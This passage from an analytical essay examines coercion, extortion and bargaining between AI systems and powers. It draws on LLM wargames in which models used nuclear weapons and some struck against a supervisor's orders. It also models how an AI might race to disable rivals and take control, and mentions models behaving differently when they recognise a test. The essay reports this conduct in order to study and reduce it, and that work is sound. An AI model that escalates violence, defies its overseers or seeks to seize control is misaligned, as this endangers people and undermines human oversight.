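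Payne's data also allow a comparison between what each side announced and what it did, which the historical record lacks. When Claude chose actions from the top half of the ladder, it matched its announcement 40% of the time and went beyond it the other 60%. These results do not look like those of a player that makes large threats and backs down, though the announcements were about the current turn and a conditional threat might have gone differently. GPT-5.2's opponents, by contrast, learned to discount its warnings in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games. It became far more aggressive in games with a deadline and won 75% of them.

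At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once, in a game that Gemini played. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen something short of all-out war, and a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, to represent accidents and disobedience, changed its choice. The simple models of threats leave out this risk that a power preparing to do terrible harm, in order to make its threats believable, could do that harm by mistake.

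The models chose different kinds of targets. Gemini once threatened to launch its whole arsenal at its rival's cities. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid population centres even when it was close to defeat. If such differences persist in more capable systems, how many bystanders get hurt may depend a lot on whose model is bargaining.

Other studies found lower rates of violence. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise a state in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its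 answers, but also most often advised against any escalation.

The set-up probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. A model giving one piece of advice has no opponent who escalates in return and no losing position to recover from. The answers were also not very stable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

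Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine engaged when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study also found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after the researchers primed them with coercion, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation in that simulation included economic pressure and heated rhetoric, which are milder than the acts Payne describes.

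Earlier wargames had found the same tendency. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which every model escalated to some degree, with rare jumps to extreme violence. It also describes later simulations with 12 models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem.

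A test from November 2026 had much lower stakes but shows more directly how coercion affects bargaining. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of AI agents try to arrange a meeting for users who wanted different times. An agent that negotiated fairly got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs. When the researchers told it to coerce the other agent and gave it tools for imposing penalties, it succeeded in 53.5%. But almost none of the coercive runs ended in a compromise, and 44.7% ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users.

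Most of the breakdowns occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. It tended to offer a compromise time, while the coercing agent tended to hold out for its own. The 44.7% is an upper limit because the coercion runs stopped after eight turns, while the other runs had twelve. The results also reflect the instruction to coerce, which some models largely ignored. Two Claude models made a threat in only 21 of 4,461 coercion runs across all the study's settings.

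### Spite, and what a game can show

None of these games isolates spite or vengefulness. Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed measuring both, along with the tendencies to make large threats and to punish wrongdoers out of all proportion. The agenda explains what to measure and how, but contains no results. One of its questions is whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. That side effect would complicate efforts to make AI systems firm against extortion.

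The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as part of its work on model "personas", or bundles of traits that tend to appear together. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists several publications on the subject, including a collection of research ideas and a paper on how models come to explore different motivations in training. These publications concern where such traits might come from and do not establish how common they are in the most capable models.

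In related research, *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. Such a model might carry out a failed threat at a loss if it saw the refusal as unfair. But people also punish selfish acts, and doing so is different from wanting others to suffer. Little of this research has dealt with extortion itself, apart from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which concerns how an agent should respond to threats.

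A game can show that a model is able to do something, such as build a reputation for restraint and then exploit it. It can also show that a change in the situation changes the model's behaviour, as with the priming in the Greenland study. Payne's deadlines, however, came with different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain why GPT-5.2 became so aggressive.

A game cannot establish a rate that carries over to real crises. Payne's scenarios had winners and losers, which gave the models a reason to fight on, and the instructions described some leaders as tolerant of risk. No one would have died whatever the models chose. Anthropic advises caution even about the frequencies in its own tests of AI misbehaviour, because its researchers deliberately looked for failures and a model may act differently if it recognises a test. Taylor accepts that nobody can yet simulate high-stakes conflict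 well enough to check whether a measurement predicts what a system would do in such a conflict.

Models may be more violent in a game than in reality because they know it is a game. But *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) suggests that models also play people as nicer than they are, so a simulation of human leaders could miss some of the cruelty real leaders would show in a crisis.

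### How often threats end in harm, and how much

The chance that a threat is carried out is the chance that the target refuses multiplied by the chance that the threatener then goes ahead. The record gives a rough range for refusal. In Greenhill's refugee cases, 27% of coercers got nothing, and in Sechser's military cases, 59% got less than they had demanded. There is no good estimate of how often threateners go ahead after a refusal, so the table uses three possible values.

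| Chance of going ahead after a refusal | If 27% of targets refuse | If 59% refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 14% | 30% |
| 90% | 24% | 53% |

The 30% chance in the earlier calculation about Alice is therefore possible, but it requires both a high rate of refusal and a threatener that carries out its threats half the time. Bluffing is common in human politics, so the upper row may fit governments better. AI systems that could commit themselves in advance would belong near the bottom. Claude never did less than it announced at the highest levels of Payne's game, which supports this placement, though it is only one model in a few games.

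The record is even weaker evidence about the size of the harm, because the worst cases are so rare. Sechser's list includes 27 occasions when a nuclear state threatened a non-nuclear one and did not get full compliance. None led to a nuclear attack. But even if each had carried a 10% chance of one, there would still have been about a 1 in 17 chance of no attacks. Some of the 27 may not have involved a nuclear threat at all, which makes the absence of attacks less informative still.

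Sechser also leaves out threats between countries already at war, which excludes the only use of nuclear weapons so far. In July 1945 the Allies told Japan to surrender or face destruction, and the United States bombed Hiroshima eleven days later. Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Since then, any state considering whether to carry out a nuclear threat has had to weigh what it would lose, and that may be the main reason none has done so. A power that could cause suffering on a vast scale while losing little itself would have less reason to hold back, but there is no historical example of one.

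## Whether a single controller has anyone to threaten

Every case in the record of coercion has two sides, one of which wanted something the other could refuse. The argument's fourth premise, that a single controller neither makes nor receives threats, is strongest if we take "control" literally. A threat is a way to change someone else's choice. A power that controlled every choice would never need to make threats, and nobody could threaten it, because it would also control the choice to make a threat.

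A real controller would not make every choice itself. Bostrom's singleton must be able to prevent any challenge to its supremacy, but it can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Whether a controller has anyone to threaten therefore depends on which choices it leaves to others and what they could do with them.

### Punishing subjects

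A ruler with no foreign enemies still has subjects who may disobey. When someone breaks a rule and the ruler inflicts the announced punishment, that punishment is an executed threat. The target and the victim are usually the same person, though rulers have also punished offenders' families.

Some terror has a different purpose. VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* describes how Stalin's police had terror plans to fulfil, much as factory managers had production plans. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) uses Stalin's archives to test a model in which a dictator with poor information about enemies knowingly kills and imprisons people who are not enemies. Someone arrested to fill a quota could not have avoided arrest by obeying, so the arrest did not carry out a threat against that person, though it probably frightened the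 neighbours.

Better surveillance might reduce both kinds of violence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI cuts the cost and labour of watching a whole population and helps police act before any offence. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled a government that tries to stop an opposition group from organising. New technology makes both organising and preventing it easier. However, the government has more reason to repress when the opposition tries harder, while repression gives the opposition less reason to try. In the model, better technology therefore leads to more preventive repression and makes the government more likely to succeed. Shootings of protesters might then become rarer because the government would have prevented the protests.

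That is a prediction about successful prevention. Deterrence can get worse before it gets better. Suppose a million people are tempted to break a rule. The benefit of breaking it ranges evenly across them from 0 to 100, and anyone punished loses 100. People break the rule if their benefit is greater than 100 multiplied by the chance that the ruler catches them.

| Chance that the ruler catches an offender | People who break the rule | People the ruler punishes |
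|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Going from poor to moderate surveillance nearly triples the number of punishments, and only very good surveillance brings it down again. It is hard to say where today's dictatorships are on this scale. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu argues that surveillance lets a dictator identify and target real opponents, and spend less on keeping everyone else content. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, Xu did find that more surveillance led to more targeted repression. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, found that recent autocracies had become less violent, but they link this to propaganda and censorship, so the finding is weak evidence about surveillance. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* expresses doubt that autocrats will ever get reliable, large-scale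 prediction, and describes cycles in which China tightens its controls and then abruptly loosens them.

A harsher punishment would also reduce disobedience in this model. If offenders lost 1,000, a 10% chance of being caught would deter everyone, and the ruler would never have to punish anybody. That gives a ruler who can punish easily a reason to threaten something extreme. But real people misjudge risks, lose their tempers or refuse on principle, and courts convict the innocent. If a ruler of ten billion subjects wrongly punished one in 10,000, a million innocent people would suffer, and harsher sentences would make them suffer more. For digital minds, a sentence could last far longer than a human life. A single controller could therefore cause vast suffering by carrying out threats, even without a rival.

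Obedient AI could remove most of the need for threats by preventing offences instead of punishing them. Bostrom also lists mind control among the technologies that might keep a singleton stable forever, and a ruler who could change what people wanted would have no reason to threaten them. But that would end threats by taking away people's choices, which could be terrible in other ways.

### Guards, heirs and AI systems

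Most threats to a ruler come from insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined how 303 dictators lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed 20. Foreign intervention removed 16, or about 5%, so abolishing foreign powers would have removed only a small part of the danger, even if some of the coups had help from abroad.

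Svolik explains this by noting that no independent authority can enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies. Violence is the last resort for settling their disputes, as it is between states. The allies' only real protection against a dictator who tries to take more power is the threat to depose him. A few dictators, such as Stalin in his later years, become so strong that this threat is no longer credible. Svolik calls them established autocrats and notes that their allies rarely bring them down; Stalin held power until he died of a stroke.

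Even an established autocrat needs people to carry out orders. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik, 2012) quotes David Hume's remark that an emperor could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". In Romania in 1989, the army stopped using force against protesters, and within three days Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest. Guards can also use their position to bargain. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models security agents who can use political influence to take some of what the ruler gains from power.

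These insiders mostly threatened the ruler's position or life, and had little reason to threaten suffering for third parties. A ruler whose guards could depose him is also not a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The history mainly suggests that a human dictator of the whole world would seldom be a singleton, and that even if he were, his death might end it, because several heirs could each control part of the army.

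A ruler who replaced the guards with AI systems that always obeyed could command overwhelming force without having to keep anybody loyal. Systems that did not always obey would have the guards' old bargaining position and be harder to intimidate. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because even their harshest methods cannot force an AI agent to confess or comply. This assumes that such states will not learn to control their AI systems in other ways. A state could retrain a disobedient system or switch it off without having to frighten it, provided the system could not prevent this.

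If the controller were itself an AI, its guards might be copies of it. Copies with the same goals would have nothing to bargain over. But if they learned from different experiences and their goals drifted apart, the controller could turn into several powers.

### Dissidents with computers

Suppose South controls the whole world and cares about simulated minds. A dissident with a private computer and no hope of overthrowing South could still create such minds and threaten to torment them unless South met a demand.

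By the three ratios in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, this could be an attractive threat. South owns so much that meeting most demands would be a small loss to it compared with the harm to a large number of victims, so r2 is low. That harm would also matter far more to South than the expense of running a computer would matter to the dissident, so t is high. South's main advantage is that it can lower r1 by punishing anyone it catches, but this will not deter dissidents who expect to escape or who care more about their cause than about what happens to them.

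The threat could also be very large. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star. At that rate, a dissident with a billionth of the computing power around one star could run 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

South would be safe only if it could both watch everyone and stop the computer before any harm began. Total surveillance alone might just convince South that the dissident was serious, because being easy to read can help a threatener, as it did in the simulation of games like Chicken.

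Refusing every demand would help if dissidents expected it, since giving in to one would encourage others. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an auction in which several extortionists outbid each other with ever larger threats and the target cannot satisfy them all. Baumann tentatively doubts this would work, because a target facing many threateners has more reason to refuse them all. But refusal would not stop a dissident who misjudged South or who wanted to hurt it whatever it did.

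So a controller that cares about simulated minds needs to be the only one able to harm them, as well as the only ruler. It would have to control or inspect every computer powerful enough to run them, and Bostrom thought that wider use of cryptography could make strong central control harder. A controller that did not care about suffering would be immune to these threats, but it would probably be worse for everyone else.

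### Distant colonies and civilisations

A controller's power is also limited by distance. According to Bostrom, many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. Colonies close enough to affect each other are a harder problem. A signal can take tens of thousands of years to cross our galaxy, so a controller on Earth might hear of a distant colony's rebellion long after it had succeeded. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* warns that a single colony could endanger a whole galactic civilisation by releasing destructive, self-replicating probes. The warning is about destruction, but a colony that could do this could presumably also extort the others. A controller might avoid the problem by settling space only with AI systems that shared its goals and were very unlikely to change them.

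Distance makes extortion between civilisations harder. If two civilisations were a million light years apart, a threatener would wait at least two million years for an answer, and the target could not easily check whether there were any victims. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that it may be hard to show commitment to a threat that can only be carried out in the distant future. Threats between civilisations seem a minor problem until two of them expand far enough to meet, and then neither would be a single controller in the region they shared.

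### Threats without any contact

Some researchers think that agents might influence each other's choices without communicating. If you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against somebody who thinks exactly as you do, your choice cannot cause theirs, but they will probably choose whatever you choose, and this may be a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies the idea to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain many civilisations that reason in similar ways. If we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they do the same for ours. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* presents this as a way for everyone to get more of what they value.

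If cooperation can work like this, perhaps threats can too. A distant power might work out which beings a controller here cares about, and resolve to harm similar beings in its own region unless the controller does what it wants. The controller might work out that this power exists and comply, even though the two have never communicated. Ruling everything within reach would then not protect the controller from threats, and the number of possible threateners could be huge.

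*Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) criticises a story by Scott Alexander in which civilisations in separate universes simulate each other and strike bargains. It argues that such trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. This argument may not rule out every version of the idea, because some do not use simulations. In *acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that two civilisations could reach an agreement more efficiently by writing proofs or arguments about each other than by simulating each other.

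A more basic difficulty is that the target doesn't know what the threatener wants. One reply in the forum discussion *Is acausal extortion possible?* is that if every possible being exists somewhere, every combination of demand and punishment exists too. Some beings would punish the target for building a temple and others for not building one, so their threats give the target no overall reason to do either. The reply is weaker if some threateners are much more common than others, but the target would then need to know which ones.

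Ignoring the threat should also work better against a distant rival than a nearby one. A nearby rival can visibly commit itself first, while a distant one can only predict how the target will respond. If it predicts that the target will ignore the threat, it has nothing to gain from making it. It could resolve to carry out the harm anyway, but it would be spending resources on the harm with no prospect of a reward.

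Taking these links between decisions seriously may even be a reason not to make threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an agent might believe that if it decides to extort others, similar agents are more likely to extort it. Critch thinks that civilisations that reason this way would pay more attention to widely acceptable norms, such as respect for one another's boundaries, than to deals with a particular stranger. A reader objects that the more powerful a being is, the less interest it has in cooperation, which would apply especially to a single controller. But the same reader doubts that any being could know that nobody else anywhere was as powerful.

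Together, these objections make such threats look much less worrying than threats from rivals who can communicate, though none of the objections rules them out. Such threats also have little bearing on whether one power is safer than several, because several powers on Earth would face the same distant threateners.

### The contest to become the single controller

Unless everyone agrees to create a single controller, rivals will first compete for the position. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this contest between AI systems. The first system that could disable all its potential rivals has a reason to do so before they can defend themselves. It succeeds if

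A < L + D

where A is the time it needs to prepare and carry out an attack, L is how far the next system lags behind, and D is the time that system needs to prepare a defence. With average values of 6 for A, 60 for L and 3 for D, the leader almost always wins. If A is 30 and L is 15, it almost never does.

A lagging power may be able to harm others before it can defend itself, though a sudden victory by the leader would leave no time for bargaining. Suppose the leader needs 20 days to attack. Its rival is 15 days behind and then needs another 10 days to build a defence, but only two to put beings that the leader cares about at risk. The leader will win, because the defence would not be ready until day 25, but the rival can make threats from day 17 until the attack on day 20. It may be desperate enough to do so, since it is about to lose everything.

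*AI Neorealism* argues that if attacking is easier than defending and AI systems cannot make credible commitments to each other, the best strategy for their militaries may be to strike first and retaliate on a growing scale. Systems designed to accept correction from humans might be especially bad at making such commitments, presumably because their overseers could change them later.

High stakes may not make the rivals more careful. In the earlier game of Chicken, where winning was worth 1 and yielding cost 1, a crash that cost each player 10 happened only 1% of the time. In a contest for permanent control, yielding might be almost as bad as crashing. Suppose yielding costs 9, winning is worth 9 and a crash still costs 10. The same calculation gives

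chance of standing firm = 9 / (9 + 10 − 9) = 90%

and a crash happens 81% of the time. In a world that stayed multipolar, the loser of one dispute could recover and bargain again, so yielding would usually cost less.

The rivals could avoid this by sharing power. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that competing powers may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. But such a deal faces an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. If one side later gained complete control, it would be protected from threats, and nobody could make it keep its promise to share. Its rivals would therefore find that promise hard to believe beforehand.

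The contest could also cause suffering after it ended. Suppose North commits itself to punishing South's co-religionists if South resists, and then defeats South. With no rival left to threaten, North would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. But if North made its threat believable by building it into the AI system that now rules the world, the system might carry it out anyway. It would have the whole world's resources, and nobody could stop it.

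One reason for hope is that the contest might come before anyone can run simulated minds in very large numbers, which would limit the threats available at the time. But a contender could still commit to carrying out a threat later if it won.

### Which controllers escape

Bostrom's definition of a single controller is broad enough to include many powers bound by an inescapable ban on threats, because they would be unified with respect to threats. The premise therefore gives no reason to prefer a dictator to a federation that could enforce such a ban.

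A federation might not be able to prevent these threats. Forethought's essay expresses doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. A power that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to stay out of the federation. A dictator would not need everyone's agreement but would still depend on guards.

| Kind of controller | Would it punish subjects to deter them? | Could insiders bargain with it? | Could dissidents use simulated victims against it? |
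|---|---|---|---|
| Human dictator | Yes | Usually | Only if the dictator cared about them |
| AI that cares about suffering but does not control all powerful computers | Sometimes | Only if its parts had different goals | Yes |
| AI that cares about suffering and controls all powerful computers | Rarely, if it could prevent offences | Only if its parts had different goals | Hardly ever |
| AI indifferent to suffering | If punishing was cheaper than preventing | Only if its parts had different goals | No |
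| Federation that enforces a ban | Yes, perhaps mildly | Yes, if members could defect together | Yes, unless it controlled the computers |

In all five cases, no rival great power within the controller's reach can use suffering as leverage against it while it lasts. The premise's stronger claim, that a controller neither makes nor receives threats to cause suffering, is nearly true only for an AI that has secure control over its own parts and every powerful computer, and can prevent disobedience without punishing it. Even for that AI, the claim would hold only from the day it took control, and only if it had made no earlier commitment that it would still carry out.

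## Ways to stop threats or make them harmless

A single controller would be a very hard remedy to achieve if only an AI with secure control of every powerful computer could nearly escape threats to cause suffering. It might be easier to leave power divided and defuse the threats. The worst case would then come from how rivals bargain rather than from the mere existence of rivals. Targets could refuse to give in, powers could join together to punish threateners, or a target could give threateners something harmless to threaten instead.

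### Refusing every demand

Suppose Bob, in the button example, commits himself never to pay. As before, this removes Alice's motive only if she believes him before she binds herself to press the button. Otherwise she will make the threat, he will refuse, and she will press it. Although threatening someone who never pays is irrational, she may have committed herself when she expected him to pay.

Before this policy, Bob refused 30% of the time and lost $3,700 on average. The policy helps him only if Alice believes it often enough.

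| Chance that Alice believes Bob in time | Chance that she presses the button | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No policy of refusing | 30% | $3,700 |
| 50% | 50% | $5,000 |
| 65% | 35% | $3,500 |
| 80% | 20% | $2,000 |
| 95% | 5% | $500 |

At 65%, the policy saves Bob money but makes Alice more likely to press the button. If the button hurt other people, a policy that helped Bob could harm them.

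Some threateners would go ahead even if they believed the target would refuse. Baumann's 2019 model of private information allows for threateners that gain by carrying out a threat, perhaps because it improves their reputation with other targets.

Refusal also leaves threateners worse off, so they may want to discourage it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann says threateners might punish a target for adopting a policy of refusal, and the punishment would harm whatever the target really cares about. Baumann doesn't find this decisive and thinks a firm commitment to refuse might still be valuable.

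A target that refuses all threats must be able to distinguish them from honest offers. If it mistakes an honest offer for extortion, it will miss out on a good trade. Baumann expects AI systems to find this distinction quite difficult.

Some language models may already tend to resist threats. In early trials for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions to get more varied behaviour. But this tendency only deters threateners who know about it.

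### Laws and coalitions against threats

Powers could also agree to punish anyone who makes threats, so that safety no longer depended on each target's willingness to resist. Alice expects to gain $550 from threatening Bob. If a coalition fined her only for pressing the button, which she does 30% of the time, the fine would have to exceed about $1,830 to deter her. If it fined her for making the threat at all, and caught her half the time, $1,100 would be enough.

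Punishing the threat itself is better for the victims than punishing only the harm, because a fine that comes after the harm can't undo it. But threats that work are hard to detect, since the target may comply quietly. The coalition would also have to distinguish threats from trades.

The earlier bargain between North and South suggests why Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such a law would be both stable and agreeable to everyone. If only North could make threats, a ban would cut its share from 77.5 to 50. If both could, a ban would leave the shares unchanged and make failed talks less harmful. So powers that can hurt each other equally have good reason to agree to a ban, but a power with an unusual ability to cause harm does not.

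South could try to pay North to accept a ban. If one negotiation in ten breaks down, North averages 69.25 without a ban and South averages 14.25. With a ban, each averages 45. A ban combined with any payment from South to North between 24.25 and 30.75 would therefore leave both better off. But South would still be paying because North is able to torment people, and other powers might acquire the same ability before signing.

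Keeping the coalition stable is a separate problem. Enforcement burdens whoever does it but benefits every potential target, so each member would rather leave it to the others. A member that grew strong enough could also leave. A coalition that no member could ever defy would be close to a single controller. An imperfect coalition might still prevent many threats, as laws against blackmail do.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

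Surrogate goals are meant to make a threat harmless even if the threatener carries it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work in 2016 by Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies cooperation between AI systems. Baumann named the idea and first wrote about it publicly in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives a simple example. Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him. Alice wants him out of the local market and could threaten to spend $100 on advertising against his business. A surrogate goal would work like this:

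1. Bob makes his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping her from spending $100 on hostile advertising.
2. Alice finds out about the new goal and is convinced that it is real.
3. She threatens to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market. This costs her no more than the advertising would, and the agent is just as likely to give in.
4. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have done before. If it refuses, Alice burns her $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

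In the button example, Alice could threaten to burn $500 instead of pressing the button. She would still gain $550 on average, but Bob's average loss would fall from $3,700 to $700. Similarly, South's AI could care as much about North destroying some of its own wealth as about North tormenting South's co-religionists. South might still lose the territory, but refusing would no longer lead to torment.

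Baumann's example is an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the goal would seldom interfere with the agent's other goals. Another way to avoid interference is to have the agent object to a sphere only if someone makes it as part of a threat.

But the less a surrogate goal interferes with an agent's other goals, the harder it may be for others to believe the agent has it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that we learn what agents value largely by watching what they do. An agent that keeps avoiding death clearly wants to live, while one that never does anything about platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them. An AI system might solve this by letting others inspect its goals. If the threatener isn't convinced, it will threaten the real goal, which is no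 worse than what would have happened without the surrogate goal.

Threatening the surrogate must also be at least as attractive as threatening the real goal. If the two were equal, Alice would have no reason to switch. Bob's agent could make burning $99 count for as much as $100 of advertising, so switching would save her a dollar. A much bigger discount would make extortion more profitable and invite more of it. The threatener might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making bigger spheres count as worse, so that a threatener can increase the pressure without also threatening the real goal.

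Surrogate goals are harder to use when a threat has several targets. If a woman's whole family wants her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on all of them, but a threat to create her sphere puts pressure only on her, so a threatener might prefer the death threat. The same problem could arise if several powers cared about one captive population, because tormenting it would put pressure on all of them at once. They would need surrogate goals that North could threaten together, and Baumann thinks this would be difficult to coordinate.

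The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it because the agent would not want to keep its new goal. Once it cared about spheres, it would have reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no more changes. Alternatively, it could follow a decision theory that chooses a whole policy in advance, which would let it take threats to make spheres seriously without changing its goals.

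### What the target doesn't know

The discount can be tiny only if the target knows what each threat would cost the threatener. In Baumann's model of private information, the threatener knows both costs and threatens whichever goal is cheaper to attack, while the target has to guess. If the target's uncertainty about each cost follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate is cheaper to attack by μ on average, the chance that the threat goes to the surrogate is

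Φ(μ / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. But a cheaper threat also gives the threatener a better bargaining position. In Nash's bargain, each unit by which a fully credible threat becomes cheaper raises the payment by half a unit.

| Average discount on the surrogate (μ) | Chance that the threat goes to the surrogate | Average extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
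| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Giving up about 1 unit to deflect 92% of executed threats is clearly worthwhile if the target would otherwise lose 100 units to them on average, but if it would lose only 1 unit, it would give up more than it saved. This trade-off is least troubling for the largest threats, provided the target cares about the victims.

A different problem arises if the threatener is unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) considers a threatener that badly wants to avoid picking a target that turns out not to care. Suppose it knows exactly how vulnerable the real goal is, but its estimate for the surrogate is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. In one version of the model, the surrogate's median vulnerability must be about 1.6 times that of the real goal. If the estimate is typically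 off by a factor of 20, the surrogate must be about 90 times as vulnerable, which would be a severe loss of bargaining power. Baumann says it isn't clear that real threateners have such preferences. Letting others inspect an AI's goals would reduce the uncertainty.

### Whether harmless threats would stay harmless

Vojtěch Kovařík, who worked with Oesterheld and Conitzer on the model of simulating other players, has raised a more basic objection. If a caravan's guards promise to treat toy guns exactly like real ones, bandits might as well carry toy guns, and nobody gets shot. But resisting is now safe, so the caravan's owner has a reason to hire guards who always resist. If the bandits expect this, they will go back to real guns. And if the owner has already hired the new guards, people will die in robberies that would once have ended in surrender.

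Oesterheld replied that he and the other proponents already knew about this condition, and that it is sometimes easy to meet. An agent that changes its own goals right away will make all its later decisions with the new goals, so it won't want to resist more. In a single dispute, both sides could sign contracts that pay their lawyers according to how well they do in the modified game. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would be paid to ignore this. Oesterheld admits that a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. He also agrees that it would be a problem if someone planned to adopt a surrogate goal in 20 years and made many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan.

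Kovařík worries more about a world in which many institutions keep sending AI systems to bargain for them. Once harmless threats were common, each institution would gain by making its systems tougher, and those that didn't might lose out. An institution could respond by building a reputation for keeping its promise, so that bandits would bring toy guns for its caravans and real guns for the others. This works only if bandits can tell that its guards are no tougher than they would have been otherwise, which seems hard to check while humans are still choosing the guards.

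The objection seems strong when people adopt surrogate goals slowly and keep changing their AI systems. It seems much weaker when a system adopts a surrogate goal before making any other commitments and then does all the bargaining itself.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed the idea into a more general theory of safe Pareto improvements. A surrogate goal is one example. In another, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory if they failed to agree would hold a lottery for it instead. Each country's chance of winning the lottery would equal its chance of winning the war, and both would make the same demands as before.

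*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, but the second player would never do this because swerving is always better for them. The players write down their choices and reveal them at the same time, and a binding agreement then determines what they actually do.

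| Choices on paper | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This preserves the strategic structure of the game, so the players should make the same choices on paper as they would have made in reality. Neither does worse than before, whatever they choose. If the first dares and the second swerves, for example, the second actually concedes and the first pays back 3 of the 8. If both dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash.

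In another scheme, the players never crash. Before playing, they sell an outsider the right to collect a payment if both write "dare". They then always take the actions that produce the most in total, and use payments to leave each player as well or badly off as the written choices would have originally. In one version of Chicken, the right is worth 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If each player dares one time in six, the outsider should pay about 0.67 for it, which the players share. If a crash represents an executed threat, this scheme replaces all of the harm with payments.

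These schemes need someone to enforce the agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check after the event, such as those in legal contracts, and finds that such promises are enough for some safe improvements. Companies can rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but rival great powers may have no court with authority over them.

Random games offer some evidence of how often the schemes could help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because they give the players something else to disagree about.

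### A guarantee for programs that read each other

If rivals have to bargain over which safe improvement to use, they might fail to agree on that too. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) found a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. The first assistant's employer gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second's gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each employer 1, and both get nothing if the assistants disagree.

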